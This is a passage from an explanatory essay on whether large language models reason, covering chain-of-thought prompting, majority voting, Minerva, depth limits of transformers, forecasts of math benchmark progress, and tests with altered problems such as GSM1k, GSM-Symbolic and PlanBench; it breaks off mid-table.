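However, a prompt can also supply part of the method, and Robertson supplied much of it in 2020. Mitchell points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that someone who writes a worked example often has to know already how to solve the problem they give the model. Wei and colleagues admit this about one of their tasks, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples show the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Even so, small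 models failed with the same examples, and large ones could apply the procedure to names of three or four words after seeing only names of two, though less accurately.

The table shows roughly how much the worked examples contribute. On MultiArith, the instruction to think in steps added 61 points to text-davinci-002's score, and eight worked examples added another 14. On GSM8K the gains were 30 and 8. Most of the improvement thus came from the instruction, which doesn't tell the model what steps to use. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model unsuitable examples, taken from the common-sense test, it scored 27.0 percent on MultiArith, far below its score with the instruction alone.

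Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that 19 months passed between the papers on GPT-3 and on chain-of-thought prompting, and concludes that a publicly released model had been much more capable than anyone thought. But the users of July 2020 noticed the ability to reason in written steps within weeks of GPT-3's release, though it took much longer for anyone to measure it. The scores in the table also come from text-davinci-002 and PaLM, which did not exist in 2020. Still, Kojima and colleagues report that written steps greatly improved the original GPT-3 as well, so the 2020 tests did underestimate it, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

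None of this settles whether the model reasons in the stronger senses, and Wei and colleagues leave that question open. They read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found that the written steps were correct in 48. Most of the right answers were therefore probably not lucky guesses, but correct steps don't prove that the answers depended on them.

### Majority voting and Minerva

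Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google soon found another way to improve the same model's results. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write many different solutions to the same problem. Wang's team had the model write several solutions and took the most common final answer. According to figures cited by Kojima and colleagues, this raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.9 to 74.4 percent.

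Voting works because a model's wrong answers usually differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40 attempts out of 100, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 times. One attempt has a 40 percent chance of being right, but a vote over all 100 picks the right answer. If one wrong answer comes up 45 times, the vote picks that answer, and a single attempt would have had a better chance of being right. Voting adds no information about the problem, so the gain cannot come from hints by the experimenter. It does take much more computation, and a fair comparison of two models requires the same number of attempts for each.

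In June 2022 Google combined these techniques with further training in a model called Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems on which the best model of 2021 had scored 6.9 percent. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. PaLM had scored only 8.8 percent, even with worked examples in its prompt. The extra training raised the score to 33.6 percent with a single attempt at each problem, and voting raised it to 50.3 percent.

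PaLM had not shown an ability to do competition mathematics when it wrote out its steps, and most of Minerva's gain came from training. Minerva is therefore mainly evidence that people had underestimated the pace of progress. With 540 billion parameters, it scored higher than the university student who had scored 40 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach that student's level.

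### Why written steps help

A fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive operations a model can perform, and written steps get around that limit. Gwern gave GPT-3 users this explanation in advice quoted in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of tips. Nye and colleagues give the same explanation and add a second. Inside the network, an intermediate result exists only as a pattern of numbers, in which small errors can build up from layer to layer. When the model writes the result down, it has to choose a definite symbol, such as a 6, and the next step starts from that symbol.

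Tracking a ball under cups shows how the limit on consecutive operations works. Five cups stand in a row and the ball is under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then those in 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to position 4, stays there during the second swap, moves to 5 and ends up at 1. If $p_t$ is the ball's position after $t$ swaps and $\sigma_t$ is the effect of swap number $t$, each step is

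$$p_t = \sigma_t(p_{t-1}).$$

A model that writes down the position after every swap needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap to work out the new position. A list of $n$ swaps takes $n$ such steps, and the last step is in principle no harder than the first.

A model that answers immediately has to do all its computation within its layers. If it deals with one swap per layer, it fails as soon as there are more swaps than layers. But a layer can process different parts of the text at the same time, so the first layer could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on. The next layer could merge these pairs into groups of four. For $n$ swaps, this method needs about $\log_2 n$ layers, or 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number needed still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers in the network is fixed.

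William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have proved that a single forward pass of a transformer, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit for a longer input may have more gates, within limits, but not more layers.

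Whether the cup problem belongs to TC0 depends on the number of cups. With three or four, a shortcut lets a fixed number of layers handle any number of swaps. With five or more, a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that no such shortcut exists, unless TC0 is much more powerful than most theorists believe. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track the ball among five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

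Merrill and Sabharwal also showed the result that Nwadike and colleagues cite, that an idealized transformer can simulate $t(n)$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t(n)$ tokens. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The transformer can record one step of the machine in each token and look back over these records to work out what is on the tape. Given enough tokens, it could run any computer program.

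These theorems describe what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Training may never find that setting, and the theorems' limits only have to appear on sufficiently long inputs. Kojima and colleagues tested models on a version of the cup problem in which three objects change places. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, and text-davinci-002 scored 31.3 percent without steps. The theorems cannot explain this failure, because three objects fall on the easy side of Barrington's result. A network with GPT-3's 96 layers could track them in one pass, but training had not produced one that did. With steps, the score rose only to 52.4 percent, although every step was trivial and the theorems allow a perfect score.

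Steps probably help because they divide an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. A model's training text contains 23 − 20 and 3 + 6 many times, but perhaps never a problem about 23 apples with those particular changes. Gwern suggests that models did not write steps unprompted because people rarely show their work in ordinary text, so a model that imitates it will usually go straight to the answer.

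Wei and colleagues tested some rival explanations for the gains. To check whether a model benefits just from having more forward passes before it answers, they had it write a row of dots instead of steps, and it scored about the same as when it answered directly. To check whether the steps merely remind the model of relevant knowledge, they put the steps after the answer in the prompt's examples, and the steps no longer helped. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part.

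Some models no longer have a fixed depth, which lets them do more of their work without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. It scores higher when it makes more passes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a similar technique, called "recurrent depth".

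### Whether the ability appears suddenly

Wei and colleagues found that written steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues saw accuracy fall in 2021 when their models wrote full solutions, since their main models were versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called the benefit of written steps an "emergent" ability, meaning one that small models lack and large ones have. If abilities really appear without warning at a certain size, researchers cannot predict what larger models will be able to do by testing small ones.

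Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring rule often creates the jump. A formula that Gwern uses to explain why steps help also shows how this can happen. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a problem has $k$ steps that must all be right, its chance of solving the problem is

$$A = p^k.$$

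If a problem takes five correct steps, a model that gets each step right half of the time solves 3 percent of such problems. At 70 percent per step it solves 17 percent, at 90 percent it solves 59 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 95 percent. Scores based only on final answers therefore stay near zero and then rise steeply, even when accuracy per step improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, instead of counting only perfect answers, they found gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

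The formula can also explain why steps harm small models and help large ones. Suppose that models of every size get 10 percent of five-step problems right by answering directly. Writing steps would lower the score of a small model with 50 percent accuracy per step to 3 percent, and raise that of a large model with 90 percent accuracy per step to about 59 percent. Somewhere in between, steps start to help, without any sudden change in the model. A gradual change is harder to see in the experiments because they tested few models. Wei and colleagues had only three sizes of PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times as large as the one before.

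The formula simplifies by assuming that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. It also treats all errors alike, whereas Wei and colleagues found that about half of LaMDA's wrong solutions contained serious misunderstandings and the rest only small slips. Even if the objection is right, the jump in final scores is real, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the total. But the objection does undermine the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. Measuring accuracy per step in smaller models would have given researchers some warning, while counting only correct final answers would have given them almost none.

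## Forecasts of mathematical ability set against the results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley machine learning professor who helped create MATH, paid forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on it in each of the next four years. Their forecasts, and those from later tournaments and surveys, record what people expected at the time, so there is no need to rely on memory.

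### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Besides MATH, the contest covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to professional level, and two computer vision benchmarks. One tests whether a system can recognize what is happening in short videos, and the other tests whether it can classify small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each benchmark, so Steinhardt could check both how confident they were and how close they came.

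| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered pictures | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The forecasters' two large errors were on MATH and MMLU, both tests of language models, where the results fell outside the range they had considered 90 percent likely to contain the answer. On MATH, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought any score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. They overestimated progress on the altered pictures and were nearly right about the videos, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI.

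The error on MATH was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva's record score on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the forecasters would have been somewhat too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier. But a one-day difference cannot explain why their forecasts for later years were also far too low. In 2021 they predicted 21 percent for June 2023, when the record was 69.6 percent. They predicted 52 percent for June 2025, but the best score had already reached 94.8 percent by the start of that year, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site.

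### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

The Hypermind forecasters had little incentive to work hard. The $5,000 prize for each benchmark was spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each question. The website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who made his own predictions for the contest, thought that with a more flexible form his range might well have included the MMLU result, but almost certainly not the MATH result.

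A separate forecast avoided both problems. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score for 2026. They could enter any distribution they liked. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

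When Steinhardt published the Hypermind forecasters' predictions in 2021, he was surprised that they expected a score above 50 percent by 2025. Their trend pointed to about 80 percent by 2028, and he wrote that this "still just seems wild to me". McAleese (2024) pointed out in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform* that OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent in September 2024.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He remembered someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists underestimation by AI experts among the contest's findings. For the first year, though, the evidence about experts is anecdotal. Steinhardt had not quantified his own expectation, and he later explained that the other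 expert "forecasts" he had in mind came from hallway conversations.

One reader of the results, admitting to hindsight, suggested how forecasters could have done better. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, so forecasters had reason to be very unsure about what others would achieve. Scores on new benchmarks had also jumped before. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the first paper. A forecaster who started from such cases would still not have predicted 50 percent on MATH, but would have given it a more reasonable chance.

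### What a missed forecast measures

The forecasters had to predict the best score any system would achieve by the deadline, including systems not yet built. They therefore misjudged the pace of progress, and their error is not evidence that GPT-3 could already do competition mathematics.

Comparing the forecast with the result also reveals little about how Minerva got its answers. The contest counted the highest credible score, and its rules forbade training on the test problems. A forecaster could have predicted 50 percent while believing that language models only piece together familiar solutions, as long as they expected the models to become very good at it. They could also have believed that the models reason and still predicted 12 percent, because they expected them to stay bad at algebra.

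Which score counted as the best depended on what the organizers allowed. In August 2023, shortly after the deadline for the second year, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH when it could write and run programs. The contest excluded such results because its questions assumed a system without a calculator, like the students who had taken the test. Many of the harder problems come from a competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a program can often try all the possibilities. A high score obtained that way would show that the model can turn a problem into a short program, which is a useful skill but a different one from solving the problem by hand.

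### The second year

In July 2022, after Minerva was released, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" to both make forecasts and judge unclear results, but he expected few disputes. This time he did well. He slightly overestimated the result on MATH, where 69.6 percent was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and underestimated the result on MMLU, where GPT-4's 86.4 percent was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did about as well or slightly better.

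The Hypermind forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin, although they did better on MATH. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, because combining two existing models would give about 74 percent. The forecasters had until mid-August to revise, but the final result was still far outside their range. One experienced participant skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. So some of the progress that looks unpredictable was already known to some people at OpenAI and its partners.

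Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could also check whether he had been right by accident. He had listed several likely sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better use of written steps, and most of them seem to have contributed. He had overlooked that newer models would also learn from more text. Two successful forecasts are not many, but they are better evidence that he understood the causes of progress because most of his reasons also seem to have been correct.

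### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test of forecasters began the same summer, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or climate change. Others were "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted unusually well in earlier tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the participants spent four months explaining their forecasts to one another, with incentives to share their best arguments. Most of the questions were about threats to humanity, but several were about AI benchmarks.

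The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what later happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

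The last row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the domain experts 24.6 percent.

The four results were closely related, because any general improvement in language models raises scores on all four tests at once. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this treats the results as independent and so overstates how unlikely the forecasts made the combined result. The table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The experts' figures for the three benchmarks would not be embarrassing on their own, since events with a 25 percent chance are common.

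Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about recent progress. In the first stage they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent, although Minerva came close to that score at about the time they answered. Steinhardt, who examined these forecasts in 2023, thought the AI experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group's final forecasts were still too low.

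The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. So a general tendency to underestimate new technology cannot explain their errors about AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in each did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

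### The 2025 survey and its respondents

By 2025 some forecasters were no longer underestimating AI progress, at least in mathematics. Around the beginning of that year, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by its end. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, the median forecast among the survey's 421 respondents was 40 percent. The actual result was 40.7 percent.

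The accuracy of the overall median forecast is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the reported record from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. The ranges that respondents gave are better evidence of skill. Of the 132 respondents who stated a valid range that they thought 80 percent likely to contain the result, 76.5 percent gave one that did, close to the 80 percent expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

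The forecasters were more accurate on some questions than others. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, their median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, they expected 88 percent and the best model reached 80.9 percent. They also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

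These respondents differed from the forecasters of 2021 and 2022. AI Digest had found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner. That difference could easily be chance, but the survey does not show that people who expect rapid progress make better forecasts.

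These forecasters also had an easier task in some ways. They had to look only about a year ahead, and two-thirds of the ranked participants answered after o3 was announced, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The superforecasters who gave an olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance were forecasting three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed. The two results do not show how the same people would have done on the same question.

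### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026. Its mathematics question is about Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. The forecasts cannot be judged yet because the question is decided by the highest score reported by 31 December 2026, according to Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market on the same question.

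A forecast from the same month suggests that AI was again improving at mathematics faster than well-informed people expected. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, gave AI an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, but only a 20 percent chance of writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In July several systems solved every olympiad problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August Cotra considered the second prediction beaten "in spirit", because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified. Several people objected that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper.

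Cotra, who scored her own predictions with help from two language models, found mathematics "well ahead" of her forecasts, while tasks such as organizing parties and making videos were roughly on schedule. An event with a 20 percent chance is not very surprising by itself. Earlier forecasts were much further off. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2066 for machines to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

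## Tests with altered problems, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested the second claim in the first section, that a model answers new problems correctly however they are worded. They altered familiar problems in ways that should not matter to a reasoner and measured how far accuracy fell. Some changed names and numbers or added irrelevant facts. Others replaced common tasks with rare ones, such as adding in base 9 or solving letter-string analogies in a scrambled alphabet.

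The altered problem has to be about as hard as the original. Otherwise accuracy may fall because the problem is harder rather than because it is unfamiliar. Most disputes about these tests are over whether added difficulty explains the drop.

### Freshly written problems

The mildest change is to replace every problem with a new one of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models, and kept the set private.

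The GSM1k problems closely matched those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. The table gives some results for language models.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
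| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |

Yi-6B-Chat's score dropped the most, by 8 points, while the strongest models' scores hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But one of the largest drops came from a model that did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or on feedback that revealed how to solve the original problems.

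Even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, and it cannot have recalled their answers. A sceptic could still say that it pieced the answers together from similar problems, since the writers had deliberately imitated GSM8K. The French company Mistral's smaller models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, but its largest did not. Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues infer that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

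The International Mathematical Olympiad is a test of the same kind, because its problems are new every year, but it is much harder. Several AI systems solved every problem in 2026.

### New names and numbers

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable details. The baker's problem from the first section would become "A baker fills $x$ trays with $y$ rolls each and sells $z$ of them", with another blank for the baker's name. The researchers filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

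Most models scored lower on the altered questions than on the 100 originals. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0 to 82.1. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 96.0 to 92.7, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

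Some of these drops are too small to support that conclusion, because a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. That is 2.2 percentage points, and errors of up to twice that size are common. The changes for GPT-4o and o1-preview are both within this range.

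Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Many small drops can still be evidence of a decline when considered together. When they analyzed seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a real decline.

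They also noticed that the new numbers were often larger than the originals. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template produced totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors. Its score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the standard error is the wrong measure because it treats each answer like the toss of a weighted coin. They argued that someone who understands a question will get it right every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation between versions needs explaining. They accepted that the drops were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. As for the size of the numbers, they had checked that models such as Gemma 2 9B make few mistakes in such sums.

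Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models with a better method, which compares each question with its own variants and allows some questions to be harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one such change, so the effect is real for some models. However, the new numbers in the variants tended to be larger, and correcting for this left only four significant changes.

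The causes also seemed to differ. Phi-2's score no longer dropped when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so it had probably been making mistakes with larger numbers. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a small mathematics model, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. The tests with changed numbers are therefore evidence that some small models of 2023 and 2024 relied on such patterns, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of that time or any later ones.

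### Irrelevant clauses

Adding irrelevant information lowered models' accuracy far more than changing the numbers did. In one question by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

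| Model | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Ivanova and colleagues found these drops statistically significant for all 25 models and considered them the most interesting result in the paper. For some models the drop remained even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

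One objection is that people usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader who learns that five kiwis were small may suppose that Oliver threw them away. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses meant to be irrelevant, of which 945 were usable. With all 945 included, the drop in accuracy was close to Apple's. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those questions the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

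This test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple ran its own, so the clauses, not progress since 2024, must explain why the model did so much better on the filtered questions. But the filter may have removed too much, because a clause that misleads language models may also look relevant to the language model that judges it. The filter would then discard exactly the questions that expose the weakness. A second model judged the same clauses and kept 36 percent instead of 12. Its judgments often differed from the first model's, but the drop on its selection was still within chance error.

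Ambiguity does not explain all the original mistakes, either. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90, although nothing in the question suggests charging last year's prices. The models of 2024 therefore sometimes used irrelevant numbers in their calculations, but without Apple's questions nobody can say how much of the drop came from such mistakes and how much from reasonable readings of unclear text.

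### Larger calculations

Another way to test for a general method is to make the problem bigger. Long multiplication uses the same few operations for numbers of any length. In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 59 percent. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. It fell similarly on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers.

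Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps did not fix this, nor did continuing for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. The scratchpad models that Nye and colleagues trained in 2021 had done somewhat better, since they could add some numbers longer than those they had trained on.

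Wrong answers often had correct digits in them, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which ones. They measured how much part of the input, $X$, reveals about a digit of the output, $Y$:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the digit before $X$ is known, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty afterward. The result is 1 if $X$ determines the digit and 0 if $X$ gives no information about it. The last digit of 347 × 268, for example, depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so it is 6. A model can learn this shortcut without learning to multiply, and the models got such digits right more often.

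They concluded from these results that the models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen in training, and that errors accumulate over many steps. The accumulation of errors is little evidence about reasoning on its own, since it happens to any solver that makes mistakes. By the formula $p^k$ from the section on written steps, a solver with 97.4 percent accuracy per step would match GPT-4's 59 percent over 20 steps. GPT-3's behaviour after training is better evidence for the first conclusion, because a solver with a general but slightly unreliable method would not go from near perfection to complete failure on problems just larger than those it had practised.

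The failure seems to depend on the training as well as the type of network. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi, who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*, and Stuart Shieber trained the smallest GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. They first trained it to write out the steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The model had practised on nine-digit numbers, so it may not have learned a method that works for any length, but it had clearly learned much more than how to guess the last digit.

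### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Two-digit addition is a poor test of reasoning because there are only 8,100 possible problems, few enough for a model to memorize. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore had models add in other bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 45, one adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 82, but a model that relied on familiar base-10 sums would give 81.

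"Reasoning or Reciting?" (Wu et al., 2023) tests whether models can apply a familiar procedure under changed rules. Its 11 kinds of task include judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, finding guitar chords on a retuned guitar, and running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

A model might fail only because it had not understood the new rules. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question under the same rules, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). Firestone recommends this kind of control.

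GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did consistently and substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules. The drop means that part of their success on the ordinary versions depended on procedures tied to familiar conditions. They still did better than chance on most tasks, so they were not merely recalling answers, since recalled answers would often be wrong under the new rules. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reciting and reasoning as two ends of a continuum.

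People would also do worse at many of these tasks. An accountant who adds in base 10 every day would be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but could still reason. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* acknowledges that many psychological studies have found that people reason better about familiar situations. Mitchell replies in that essay that people can at least sometimes reason without relying on the content, if they have the time and a motive, and that nobody had yet shown the same of language models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* can't settle this by itself, because the drop in the models' performance has to be compared with the drop for people who have had a similar chance to work the problem out.

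Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In late 2024, Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested o1 on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It did much better than earlier models, but its results were still worse when the task or the answer was rare. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, still lists unfamiliar content and changes of wording among the things that lower models' accuracy, although many of the studies it draws on date from 2023 and 2024.

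### Planning in disguise

The largest drops came from a test that changed only the words in the problems. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, many of them about stacking blocks. In these, the model receives the starting arrangement, the desired one and the rules (for example, a hand can hold only one block at a time), and has to write a list of moves. A program checks whether the moves obey the rules and produce the desired arrangement.

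In the disguised version, the actions have unrelated names such as "attack", "feast" and "succumb", and so do the facts about the blocks. The model still receives all the rules. A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of the names, so the two versions are the same problem for it. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati compared several models on 600 problems of each kind in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. These are the scores with no solved example in the prompt.

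| Model | Ordinary names (%) | Disguised names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | under 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | under 1 |
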